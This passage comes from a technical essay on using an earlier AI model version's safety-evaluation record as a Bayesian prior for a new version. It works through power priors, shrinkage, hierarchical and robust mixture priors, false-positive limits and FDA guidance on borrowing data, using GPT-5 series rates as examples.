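In the running example, A's rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A test of 100 answers from B has a standard error of about 1.4 points if B's true rate is near 2%. (The earlier figure of 2.4 points used the measured rate of 6%.) A's rate is therefore a more accurate estimate of B's true rate than the test result if the true change between versions is smaller than about 1.4 points. With 10,000 answers from B, the test's standard error falls to 0.14 points, and A's rate is more accurate only if the true change is below 0.1 points.

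These figures hold v1 fixed, but v1 rises with B's true rate. When v1 is allowed to rise, A's rate estimates B's true rate more accurately than a test of 100 answers does if B's true rate is between about 1.0% and 3.9%.

Tests may also be noisier than the formula implies. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. If the test's real variance were double the formula's value, the break-even change would rise from 1.4 points to 2.0.

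The developer can also average the two rates. With weight w on A's rate and 1 − w on B's, and independent sampling errors, the expected squared error is

w²(d² + v0) + (1 − w)²v1

This is smallest when w(d² + v0) = (1 − w)v1, so the best prior weight is

**w = v1 / (v1 + v0 + d²)**

At the break-even point, the best prior weight is 50%. The best weighted average always has a smaller expected error than either rate alone. If the true change is 1 point and B has given 100 answers, the best prior weight is 66%. The typical error is then 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for A's rate and 1.4 for B's.

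*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence whenever the tested build changes materially, and that results for an earlier model do not apply to its successor by default. In the formula, this means treating d as possibly very large, which puts w close to zero. The paper is right that A's record deserves no weight merely for being large. But a developer that has measured several past releases knows something about the likely size of d, and its estimates will be worse on average if it ignores that. The paper allows evaluators to reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, and a record of how much past releases changed the rate is at least as reusable.

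### What 20,000 old answers are worth

Nobody knows d before testing B, but the developer can estimate its typical size, σ, from earlier releases. Here σ² is the expected value of d², and the derivation still works with σ² in place of d².

*Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) obtains the same weights for a scientist who repeats a published study. As in the exchangeable model above, each study's true effect varies around a common average with variance τ². The difference between two studies' true effects has variance 2τ² because both vary. The same holds for versions that scatter around a fixed level, so an evaluator who has estimated their scatter must double its variance to get σ². Failing to double it would make A's record look about twice as valuable as it is.

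The Beta prior converts σ into a number of observations. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(k + 1), and setting this equal to σ² gives

k = m(1 − m)/σ² − 1

With m = 2% and a typical change of 1 percentage point, k is about 195, and B's 6 in 100 gives an estimate of 3.4%. With a typical change of 2 points, k is about 48 and the estimate is 4.7%.

The size of A's record affects the calculation only through v0, which the developer should add to σ². The table shows how many answers from B would be as informative as A's record, using the same arithmetic.

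| Answers on file from A | Typical change 0.1 points | Typical change 1 point | Typical change 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 197 | 98 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 163 | 46 |
| 20,000 | 9,900 | 193 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 19,200 | 195 | 48 |

If the rate typically changes by 1 point between versions, the second 10,000 answers from A add almost nothing to the estimate of the new version's rate. Even if it typically changes by only 0.1 points, 20,000 answers from A are worth only half as many from the new version.

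A developer can therefore discard much of an old record when the remainder is more relevant. Suppose the rate drifted while A was in use, and the last 4,000 answers come from its final weeks. With a typical change of 1 point, those 4,000 are worth 186 answers from B, compared with 193 for the full record, so any noticeable gain in relevance would justify discarding the earlier answers.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found something similar with capability scores. Its method, BenchPress, predicts a model's results on many benchmarks from a table of earlier models' results and a few scores from the new model. The researchers tested it on 27 newly released models, each time filling the table only with models released earlier. The predictions came within 4.83 points of the true values with five scores from the new model, and within 2.57 with ten. Running a few benchmarks on the new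 model improved the predictions more than adding old models to the table.

*Don't Pass@k* shows in a simulation that too heavy a prior can do harm. The researchers created eight artificial models, each with its own chance of success on 30 questions, then altered them slightly to imitate updates. They ranked the updated models using new trials of each question, and counted up to 16 of the original models' trials per question as if they were new. The old trials improved the ranking when there were few new ones, but as new trials accumulated, the heaviest priors produced a worse ranking than using no old data. Counting 16 old trials per question gave them too much weight, given how much the updates had changed the models.

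### The power prior

Medical statisticians often apply the discount directly to the old data. In a power prior, they raise the likelihood of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means multiplying the old counts by α, as *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out. With α = 1%, A's 400 bad answers count as 4 and its 19,600 good ones as 196. Adding B's results gives 10 bad answers in 300, or 3.3%.

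*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the discounted record as α × n₀ extra patients, where n₀ is the size of the old study. The main criticism it reports is that α is hard to choose. The break-even rule suggests a value. Pawel and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Ming-Hui Chen and Joseph Ibrahim, show that the power prior matches the model with varying studies when, in the notation used here,

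α = v0 / (σ² + v0)

For a typical change of 1 point, this gives α = 0.97%, or 194 answers.

The formula also shows why a discount that sounds cautious may not be. An evaluator who halves A's record still counts 10,000 old answers against 100 new ones, and estimates B's rate at 2.04%. That choice, α = 50%, assumes that releases typically change the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer also can't keep the same α as its records grow. If A's record grew from 20,000 answers to a million, α = 1% would again leave 10,000 of them, and would assume that the typical change between versions was one-seventh as large as the same α assumed before.

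*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, a trial analysis that used a power prior, gives two reasons for discounting old data. The samples may differ, and a very large old data set could otherwise overwhelm a smaller current one. Jin and Yin (2021), in *Unit Information Prior for Adaptive Information Borrowing from Multiple Historical Datasets*, share the second concern and suggest that when the old data are very large, the amount borrowed should not exceed the size of the new study. In the running example, that would cap k at 100 and give an estimate of 4.0%.

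Under the break-even rule, the size of the old record is no reason to discount it. If A and B had the same rate, 20,000 old answers should far outweigh 100 new ones. A better reason for the cap is that it limits the harm from underestimating σ. If the developer assumes a typical change of 1 point but the true change is 4, the prior raises the typical error from 2.4 points to 2.8.

### Estimating the variation from the GPT-5 series

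Williams and colleagues published rates for four successive OpenAI releases, which is enough to try the calculation on real data. Here are the rates for two of their categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Suppose an evaluator had to set the prior weights before GPT-5.4 came out. The evaluator would have had only the first three columns, which give two changes per category. The calculations below use the published rates but do not come from the paper.

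Changes in rates are best measured in logarithms because rates tend to change in proportion to their size. A rise of 10 cases per 100,000 would nearly triple the rate for self-harm but would matter much less for sexual content, where the rate was 88.7 under GPT-5.2. The natural logarithm of the hate rate rose by 1.20 and then fell by 0.76. The root mean square of these two changes is 1.01, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 up or down. For self-harm, the logarithm fell by 0.02 and then by 0.10, which corresponds to a typical factor of only 1.07.

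Part of any observed change is sampling error, and the evaluator should subtract it. The logarithm of a rate estimated from c cases has a sampling variance of about 1/c, and the sampling variance of a change between two successive versions is the sum of their variances. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three releases, which would give 23, 76 and 36 cases of hate. The average sampling variance of the two changes is then 0.05, against an average squared change of 1.01. Almost all of the change in the hate rate was therefore real, and σ stays close to 1.

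For self-harm, the same sample would contain only about 11, 11 and 10 cases. With so few, sampling error alone would typically change the measured rate by a factor of 1.5 between releases. The actual changes were much smaller, so the three rates were close partly by luck. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance gives a negative number, which an evaluator would normally replace with zero.

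The number of graded answers may have been larger than 200,000, because GPT-5's rate for extremism was 0.1 per 100,000 and a single case in 200,000 answers would be 0.5 per 100,000. But even with 900,000 answers per release, σ would be about 1 for hate and zero for self-harm.

On the log scale, the record counts as about 1/[p(σ² + v0)] new answers, where p is the category's last measured rate. GPT-5.2's 200,000 answers therefore count as about 5,700 answers from GPT-5.4 for hate, and as the full 200,000 for self-harm. If the evaluator then tested 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, the prior would have 5% of the weight for hate and 67% for self-harm.

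After the release, the hate rate more than doubled, which was in line with its past changes. Self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7. An evaluator who had ignored sampling error in the earlier self-harm changes would have been very surprised, because this drop was more than four times their typical size on the log scale. But the drop was still within sampling error, since the two rates come from roughly 10 and 26 cases.

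Small tests can also make versions look more different than they are. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive releases of Meta's Llama model with human survey results. On 14 test pairs, the two older releases matched the sign of the human result in 92.9% of cases and the newest in 71.4%, a difference of three pairs. A different model in the study scored 82.7% on the full set of pairs but 71.4% on these 14. An evaluator who treated the whole gap between releases as real would set σ too high and give the old releases too little weight.

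Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within a release with how much they changed from one release to the next. For the median category, the weekly variation was larger, although the biggest changes occurred between releases. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, which counts here as a change of version, so some of the weekly variation is variation between versions. The rest presumably comes from changes in what people asked. An estimate of σ based on averages over whole releases therefore includes changes in both the model and its users. This is appropriate for forecasting the rate in use, but it overstates how much the models themselves differ.

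### Pooling across categories

Two changes are far too few to estimate σ. If a category's log changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, two changes with a root mean square of 1 are compatible, at the 95% level, with any σ from 0.5 to 6.3. For hate, the typical change could be a factor of anywhere from 1.7 to several hundred. More answers from the same three releases would not narrow this range much. Pawel and colleagues explain that information about the variation between studies comes from the number of studies, and call estimating it from two studies alone "virtually impossible". In their model, α starts with a 20% chance of being above 0.8, and this rises only to 28% if the two studies agree perfectly.

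Few developers can wait for twenty comparable releases, but they usually track many behaviours. They can combine the changes in all of them.

The idea goes back to a surprising result from 1956. The statistician Charles Stein proved that someone who measures three or more quantities with normal errors can reduce the total expected squared error by moving all the measurements towards a common point. This holds even if the quantities have nothing to do with each other. A common version, for g measurements yᵢ with the same variance v, moves each towards their average ȳ:

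estimateᵢ = ȳ + c(yᵢ − ȳ), where c = 1 − (g − 3)v / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

If the measurements differ by little more than sampling error would produce, c is near zero and the estimates end up close to the average. If the measurements differ by much more, c is near 1 and the estimates barely move. Statisticians call this movement toward the average shrinkage.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tested shrinkage in 1975 on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average after his first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a factor of about 3.5. Their method is an example of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the same group of cases it is applied to, so each player's prior came from all 18 players' results.

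An evaluator can pool the estimates of σ² across categories, because changes on the log scale are more comparable than the rates themselves. Under GPT-5.2, the rate for sexual content was about a hundred times the rate for extremism, so shrinking the first towards the second would make no sense.

Williams and colleagues give rates for nine content categories. Excluding extremism, where GPT-5's rate was too close to zero for its logarithm to mean much, leaves eight categories and 16 changes before GPT-5.4. After subtracting sampling error, σ² averages 0.29, so a typical change is by a factor of 1.7. The table compares using this common value with estimating σ² separately for each category. The compromise in the last row combines the two, weighting the common value as if it came from four changes and the category's own estimate by its two changes.

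| Source of σ² | Typical change in hate | Value of 200,000 old answers | Typical change in self-harm | Value of 200,000 old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category's own two changes | factor 2.7 | 5,700 | none | 200,000 |
| Common value for eight categories | factor 1.7 | 17,700 | factor 1.7 | 51,000 |
| Compromise | factor 2.0 | 10,400 | factor 1.6 | 68,000 |

The compromise avoids the implausible claim that the self-harm rate never changes, but still treats the categories differently. Even with the same σ², GPT-5.2's record gets more weight for self-harm because the behaviour is rarer, so a new test of a given size measures it less precisely.

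The 16 changes are less informative than they look. Hate, harassment, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4, so they may share a cause. The evaluator can learn more about the two releases it has seen by adding categories, but not about how much releases vary in general. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the same eight categories changed by a typical factor of 1.4 after subtracting sampling error, somewhat less than the pooled estimate.

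### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

In the compromise, the choice of four was arbitrary. A hierarchical model estimates the strength of pooling from the data, by describing the cases at several levels at once. For this problem, the model could be

log p_cj = log p_c(j−1) + δ_cj, with δ_cj ~ N(0, σ_c²) and log σ_c ~ N(μ, ω²)

where p_cj is the rate of behaviour c in version j, δ_cj is its change since the previous version, and σ_c is that behaviour's typical change. The last term links the behaviours. If ω is zero, they all share one σ, and if ω is very large, each has to rely on its own history. The software estimates all of these quantities together, including their uncertainty.

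The evaluator still has to choose priors for the top level, and these matter when there are few releases. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) advise paying most attention to the prior on the variation between data sets, because it controls most of the borrowing. They also note that analysts can derive the prior for a new study entirely from earlier studies. A developer could do the same and record its prior weights before testing B.

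The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built software for statistical models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for evaluations with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at questions that belong to subjects within a benchmark. The institute says an agent's attempt at a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators often have to work with small samples. The paper's three demonstrations measured one AI model across several benchmarks, compared two AI models by subject, and estimated how reasoning effort affected several AI models on GAIA, a set of tasks for agents. On GAIA, the AI models solved many tasks either every time or never, and a statistical model that allowed for this extra variation fitted better than a plain binomial one.

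None of the demonstrations uses an older version's results as a prior for a newer one, but the same kind of model could do so by treating versions as another level. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which also uses the software, gives some reason to expect stable estimates. In that paper, methods that ignored the nested structure gave biased results that could make models appear to differ when they did not. Resampling whole groups of results takes the structure into account, but its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times more sensitive to the data regime than those of the hierarchical models.

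### The exceptional category

Pooling can hide a behaviour that differs from the rest. Stein's result guarantees a smaller total error, but an individual estimate may get worse. In Efron and Morris's data, Roberto Clemente had the highest early batting average, 0.400. Shrinkage reduced it to 0.290, and he then hit 0.346. The shrunken figure was about as far off as the raw one, and it made an outstanding player look only slightly better than average. An evaluator may care much more about the one category that has gone wrong than about the total error across twenty.

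In the GPT-5 series, pooling σ across categories makes the estimate for hate less accurate. Suppose a test of 20,000 answers from GPT-5.4 had found 8 cases of hate, or 40 per 100,000. The estimate is 33 per 100,000 with hate's own σ, 27 with the common σ, and 30 with the compromise. The rate in use was 39. The rate of hate had always been volatile, and pooling led the evaluator to expect a smaller change than was usual for that category.

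Jin and Yin make a related criticism of models that use one number to describe all differences between old and new studies. A single number cannot show which old studies are most like the new one. In their alternative, the analyst chooses the total number of observations to borrow and gives each study its own share. If the total were 200, A might supply 140 and two earlier versions 40 and 20.

The usual reply is that the evaluator can pool partially, estimating each category's σ from both its own history and that of the others, and the published rates support this. Before GPT-5.4, the three most volatile of the nine content categories were extremism, hate and sexual content involving minors. The same three changed the most with GPT-5.4, by factors of 5.6, 2.2 and 1.7. Extremism and sexual content involving minors are rare enough that sampling error could explain part of this, but some categories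 do seem to be persistently more volatile than others, and a single σ for all nine would ignore that.

Evaluators can also use the data to help decide how much to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them. They chose a partially pooled model because it did better in cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. However, this comparison measures average accuracy, so the model that scores best can still do badly on one unusual task.

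Efron and Morris proposed a more direct safeguard in 1972: limit how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. This slightly reduces total accuracy but protects exceptional cases. A developer could apply the same idea by reporting the unpooled and pooled estimates for every category, and investigating any category where the choice between them would change the release decision. For hate, the two estimates were 33 and 27, so a release threshold of 30 would have required an investigation.

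## When the new measurement contradicts the prior

A prior with a sensible mean and weight describes releases in general, but a particular release can still depart from it. Before averaging, the developer should check whether B's test result conflicts with the prior, meaning that the result would be surprising if the prior were right.

### The prior predictive check

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking a model by working out which data it would lead someone to expect, then asking how unusual the real data are. For a test of n answers, a prior π(θ) implies that x of them will be bad with probability

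P(x) = ∫ C(n, x) · θ^x · (1 − θ)^(n − x) · π(θ) dθ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x answers from n. Statisticians call this the prior predictive distribution. The evaluator adds up the probabilities of the observed count and of every more extreme count, and a small total is a sign of conflict. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, adopts a definition that Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov gave in 2006: a prior conflicts with the data if it puts most of its probability on possibilities that make the data surprising.

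If B's rate were still exactly 2%, six or more bad answers in 100 would occur about 1.5% of the time. That result is less surprising under a prior that allows for some change between versions.

| Prior for B, centred on 2% | 6 or more bad | 8 or more bad | 12 or more bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2% | 1.5% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Worth 195 observations (typical change 1 point) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
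| Worth 100 observations (1.4 points) | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Worth 48 observations (2 points) | 8.8% | 3.9% | 0.7% |

A result of 6 in 100 clearly conflicts with the belief that nothing has changed, but it is only mildly unusual for a developer whose releases typically move the rate by 1 or 2 points. A result of 12 in 100 conflicts with every prior in the table.

A test of 100 answers can show that B is worse than A's record would predict, but not that it is better. If B gave bad answers at A's rate of 2%, it would still have a 13% chance of giving none in 100, so even a perfect score would not conflict with A's record. B would have to give 183 clean answers in a row before the chance of such a run at that rate fell below 2.5%.

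### Chance, a real change or a faulty test

A surprising count can come from chance, a real change in the system, or a faulty measurement, such as a test with a stricter grader. Chance is a more plausible explanation than it looks when a developer tracks many behaviours. If 20 independent behaviours are unchanged and each has a 1.5% chance of a false conflict, the chance of at least one false conflict is about 26%.

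More answers from B will usually show whether the result was due to chance. Another 400 answers should contain about 8 bad ones if B's rate is 2%, and about 24 if it is 6%.

Collecting more answers of the same kind cannot distinguish a real change from a faulty test. The over-strict grader in the earlier example makes a true rate of 2% look like 6% no matter how many answers it grades. The predictive check cannot distinguish the two explanations either, because it only compares the count with the prior. The developer needs different evidence, which it can get by reading the flagged answers or running A through the same test.

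### The robust mixture prior

A prior worth a fixed number of observations keeps the same weight however large the conflict. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, described one that gives way. It mixes a part based on the record with a vague part that allows for almost anything:

π(θ) = w · π_record(θ) + (1 − w) · π_vague(θ)

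The weight w is the probability, before the test, that the record applies to the new version. After the test, Bayes' rule changes it to

w′ = w · P_record(x) / [w · P_record(x) + (1 − w) · P_vague(x)]

where the two P terms are the prior predictive probabilities of the observed count under each part.

Suppose the developer gives 90% of the prior's weight to A's record and 10% to a uniform prior. A's 20,000 answers estimate its rate so precisely that the developer can treat the record part as a rate of exactly 2%. The calculation for a new measurement of 6 in 100 then has three steps.

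1. The record part gives exactly six bad answers a probability of 1.14%. The uniform part gives every count from 0 to 100 the same probability, 1/101, or 0.99%.
2. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.9 × 1.14% = 1.03% for the record and 0.1 × 0.99% = 0.10% for the uniform part. The record's share of the total is 91%.
3. The record part estimates B's rate at 2%, and the uniform part, updated with the test, at 6.9%. Their average, with weights of 91% and 9%, is 2.4%.

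Repeating the steps for other counts shows how quickly the record loses its hold.

| Bad answers in 100 | Weight left on the record | Mixture estimate | Estimate from a fixed prior worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 74% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 40% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 12 | under 0.1% | 12.7% | 7.0% |

With the fixed prior, the estimate always moves halfway from the record to the new result. The mixture keeps the estimate closer to the record than the fixed prior does when the conflict is mild, and stops relying on the record when the conflict is severe. Between these extremes, the mixture's estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the count. If the grader's verdict on a single answer changes and the count rises from seven to eight, the estimate goes from 3.5% to 6.1%.

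An average is also a poor summary in that middle range. With eight bad answers, the developer's belief has two peaks, a narrow one at 2% with 40% of the probability and a broad one around 8% with the rest. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, regard strongly separated peaks as a sign that the prior has not resolved a conflict, and warn that they complicate decisions. "Probably 8%, but possibly still 2%" would be more useful to decision-makers than the average of 6.1%.

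Schmidli and colleagues point out that researchers can respond to a conflict during a trial by changing the share of new patients they assign to each group. A developer can respond by testing more. If 500 answers from B contained 13 bad ones in all, the record would recover more than 99% of the weight, but if they contained 30, it would have almost none.

### The weight and width of the vague part

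The record gains a little weight from this result, even though the result's tail probability is only 1.5%. The predictive check measures only how improbable the count is under the record, while the weights in the mixture also depend on how probable the count is under the alternative. The alternative here is a uniform prior, which spreads its probability over every count up to 100, so most of it goes to results that nobody expected, such as 40 or 70 bad answers. Six bad answers are therefore about as improbable under the uniform prior as they are for a system with a rate of 2%.

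The result therefore depends on how the developer describes the alternative. If the vague part is uniform between 0 and 20%, it gives six bad answers a probability of about 5%. The record then keeps 67% of its weight, and the estimate is 3.6%. With eight bad answers, the estimate is 8.0%.

Widening the vague part has the opposite effect. It lowers the probability of every particular count and so leaves more weight on the record, even though a wider vague part may seem more open-minded. This is a form of Lindley's paradox. In simulations by Weru and colleagues, a very wide vague part left most of the weight on the old data when the old and new data differed moderately. The usual remedy is a vague part that carries about as much information as one observation. For yes-or-no outcomes, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½) are standard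 choices, and they give similar answers here, 2.4% and 2.5%.

The estimate also depends on the starting weight. With six bad answers, a developer who began with 99% on the record would estimate 2.0%, and one who began with 50% would estimate 4.3%. Past releases can help set this weight. If about one in ten departed from the record, 10% is a reasonable weight for the vague part. Three past releases are too few to estimate that rate, so a developer with only three would have to guess.

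Weru and colleagues also found that the centre of the vague part of the prior can matter a great deal when outcomes are continuous. If that part is a normal distribution centred on the old data, it keeps pulling the estimate towards those data, and in an extreme conflict the test's false-positive rate can approach 100%. A distribution with heavier tails avoids this. The same risk applies to any evaluator who converts rates to log-odds and uses normal priors for them.

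The estimates in the table also swing sharply partly because the record part allows for no change at all. In the original version, the record part comes from a statistical model of several past trials and already includes their variation. A developer can do the same by giving the record part the width that past changes suggest. With a typical change of 1 point, the record part counts as 195 observations. The estimates for six, eight and twelve bad answers are then 3.5%, 4.9% and 11.9%, which rise much more steadily. This version seems clearly better for AI releases, because small changes are normal and only large ones should make the developer discard the record.

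None of these choices protects against a faulty test. Medical statisticians designed the method for cases where they doubt the old data and trust the new trial, so a severe conflict counts against the record. If twelve flags came from a bad grader, the mixture's estimate would include almost all of the error. Suppose the developer splits the 10% into 5% for a real change and 5% for a fault that could produce any number of flags while B's true rate stayed at 2%. After twelve flags, the record has almost no weight, and the other two explanations have 50% each because the count was equally probable under both. The resulting estimate of 7.4% therefore depends on how the developer divided the 10% before the test.

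### The commensurate prior

The robust mixture asks whether the record applies. A commensurate prior asks how closely it applies. It centres the new version's rate on the old one and treats the typical distance between them as unknown:

θ_B ~ N(θ_A, 1/τ)

where θ is usually the rate in log-odds and τ is the precision, one over the squared typical change. A large τ ties B closely to A, while a small τ lets B go its own way. The evaluator puts a prior on τ, and the test of B updates it together with the rate. According to Chen and colleagues, the prior on τ commonly has a "spike" at high precision, for the case where old and new agree, and a broad "slab" for the case where they do not. Ohigashi and colleagues relate the method to models that write each old rate as the new rate plus a bias, then shrink the bias towards zero.

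In a simplified version, the typical change is 0.1, 1 or 2 percentage points, each with a probability of one third. Each value corresponds to a Beta prior centred on 2%, and Bayes' rule reweights the three by the probability each gave to the observed number of bad answers. After six bad answers, the weights are 18%, 35% and 47%. After twelve, the weight on 2 points is 95%.

| Bad answers in 100 | Fixed prior worth 100 | Mixture, record at exactly 2% | Mixture, record worth 195 | Commensurate, three typical changes |
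|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 12 | 7.0% | 12.7% | 11.9% | 8.6% |

The commensurate prior responds more gradually than the mixtures. This version never fully discards the record, because its largest typical change is 2 points. Adding a typical change of 10 points would allow it to do so and make it behave much more like a mixture.

Its weakness is that a mild conflict between A and B changes the weights only a little, so the prior on τ largely determines the result. That prior should be based on past releases when there are enough of them. The four methods agree reasonably well at six and eight bad answers if the simplest mixture is left out. At twelve, developers should inspect the test before relying on any formula.

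### Why borrowing cannot raise power for free

Statisticians have shown that, for one common purpose, methods that borrow less from an old record when it conflicts with new data cannot provide the record's benefits without its risks.

Suppose the developer will release B only if a test of 100 answers shows that its rate of bad answers is below 5%. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a version whose rate is really 5%, which would be a false positive, or type I error. Using the test alone, it can accept at most one bad answer. This rule passes a version with a rate of 5% in 3.7% of tests. Its power, the chance of passing a version that meets the standard, is only 40% for a version with a rate of 2%.

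Now the developer adds A's record as a prior worth 100 observations, and releases B if the probability that its rate is below 5% is at least 95%. B can give up to three bad answers and still pass. The power rises to 86%, but a version with a rate of 5% passes in 26% of tests. To bring the 26% back below 5%, the developer has to return to a limit of one bad answer, so the record makes no difference.

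Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that the same thing happens with every method of borrowing, including those that adapt to conflict. The old data are fixed when the new test begins, so the result of any rule that uses them depends only on the new data. In the example, such a rule sets a maximum number of bad answers. If a rule based on the new data alone is the most powerful at a given false-positive rate, borrowing cannot produce a more powerful one at that rate.

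The paper illustrates this with a planned trial in 40 children, where a response rate of 20% or less would count as failure. Without outside evidence, the trial needs 13 responses to succeed, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Results from adults could justify lowering the requirement to 12, but that change alone would raise the false-positive rate to about 9%.

The theorem has three conditions:

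- The analyst treats the old data as fixed. If they were random draws from the same distribution as the new data, borrowing could raise power, but the analyst would then be pooling two halves of one study.
- A uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning one that does best whatever the true size of the effect. Such tests exist for a single rate compared with a fixed limit. For many other comparisons, including that of two rates, there is a best test among those that are more likely to reject a false hypothesis than a true one, and the argument still holds.
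- The false-positive rate must stay below its limit in every case the hypothesis covers, however unlikely the case may be.

Relaxing a condition can make gains possible. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) considers trials that test one drug in several diseases at once. No single test is best for every pattern of results in these trials, so researchers can choose the patterns that matter and optimise power for them. A developer that borrows across 20 behaviours is in a similar position. But according to the paper, most borrowing methods have no built-in control of false positives, and ordinary procedures for multiple tests may be better when strict control is necessary.

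Gains are also possible when the analyst can be sure that old and new differ very little. Weru and colleagues simulated a trial with 20 patients in each group and 15 outside controls, and compared borrowing from those controls with an ordinary test that had the same maximum false-positive rate. Borrowing added up to 9.8 points of power if the two sets of controls differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The gain shrank to 0.8 points when they could differ by as much as 0.5. Assurance that the difference is small has to come from outside the data, and few developers could honestly give it for a new release.

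A borrowing method can look better than it is when compared with a test that has a lower false-positive rate. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend giving the test without borrowing the same false-positive rate before comparing power. In the release example, an ordinary test with a false-positive rate of 26% also accepts three bad answers, so it is the same rule as the borrowing method and has the same power of 86%.

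### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians accept the theorem but question its third condition. The 26% applies to a version whose rate is exactly 5%. Under a prior worth 100 observations and centred on 2%, B has a 3.9% chance of having a rate of 5% or higher. If that prior is right, 0.7% of the versions that pass with three or fewer bad answers will have a rate that high. The developer deciding whether to release B cares about the 0.7%, and insisting on 5% in the worst case means ignoring what the developer knows about A.

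*Bayesian methods* makes this argument about TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis whose prior comes from an earlier trial. Stricter thresholds would cancel the gain in power, so the paper treats objections to the higher false-positive rate as objections to using a favourable prior at all. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) is more cautious, accepting that trust in the outside evidence can justify a "reasonable" increase in false positives if the analysts calculate its size.

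The reply is convincing, but it depends entirely on the prior. Suppose B has a new base model, and versions with new base models average 5% in the developer's files, with a prior worth the same number of observations as before. If the developer still uses A's 2% in its release rule, 14% of the versions that pass will have a rate of 5% or higher. The developer chooses the prior and also wants to release its product, which is a good reason to report the 26% alongside the 0.7%.

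As a compromise, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, keep the informative prior but adjust the threshold for a positive result according to how much the new data conflict with it. The analyst can then state in advance how much extra false-positive risk, or loss of power, to accept at each degree of conflict. A developer could similarly allow three bad answers when a rerun of A matches its record, and only one when it does not.

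### What the FDA asks of borrowed data

The FDA's draft guidance, published for comment in January 2026, is not binding and concerns drugs, but it is a useful standard for anyone who wants old data to count towards a decision. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the guidance as mainly calling for explicit success criteria, carefully justified priors and advance study of how the design performs. The agency had already accepted borrowing from earlier data in 2022, when it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, based on an analysis that combined the main trial with an earlier, smaller one.

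The FDA considers strict control of the false-positive rate appropriate when Bayesian methods merely help to run a complicated trial. When the point is to use outside evidence, sponsors (the companies running the trial) may instead agree with the agency to judge success by the probability that the drug works. The FDA also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows from outside evidence. The rate is calculated as if the drug has no effect, which contradicts a prior based on evidence that it has one, and it doesn't reflect that adaptive methods borrow less when the data conflict.

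In exchange for this freedom, sponsors have to document a great deal. Before the trial, they should:

- justify borrowing by showing that the old data are relevant and explaining why a trial without them is not feasible
- search for all relevant evidence, including unfavourable results, and explain why they left any source out
- fix the prior and the method of discounting in advance
- state how many patients the prior is worth across the plausible range of results
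- simulate conflicts of different sizes, including the case where the drug does nothing
- calculate how often decisions would be right under several "design priors", which describe what may be true, as well as the "analysis prior" used in the final calculation.

The 0.7% and 14% above are an example of the last item. After the trial, sponsors should report how far the data conflicted with the prior and show the results with more and less borrowing.

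The FDA's case for discounting applies especially to large AI records. If a sponsor gave adult results full weight in a trial for children, the adult results would often meet the success criteria by themselves, regardless of the children's results. Fully pooling A and B has the same defect. Even if all 100 of B's answers were bad, the pooled estimate would be 500 in 20,100, or 2.5%, so B could not fail a release limit of 5%.

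The guidance also suggests reanalysing old data with the new trial's methods, which for AI would include regrading A's stored answers. It warns that reanalysis can introduce bias if the analyst fits random highs in the old results. A developer can reduce that risk by choosing the grader and the sample before seeing the regraded rate.

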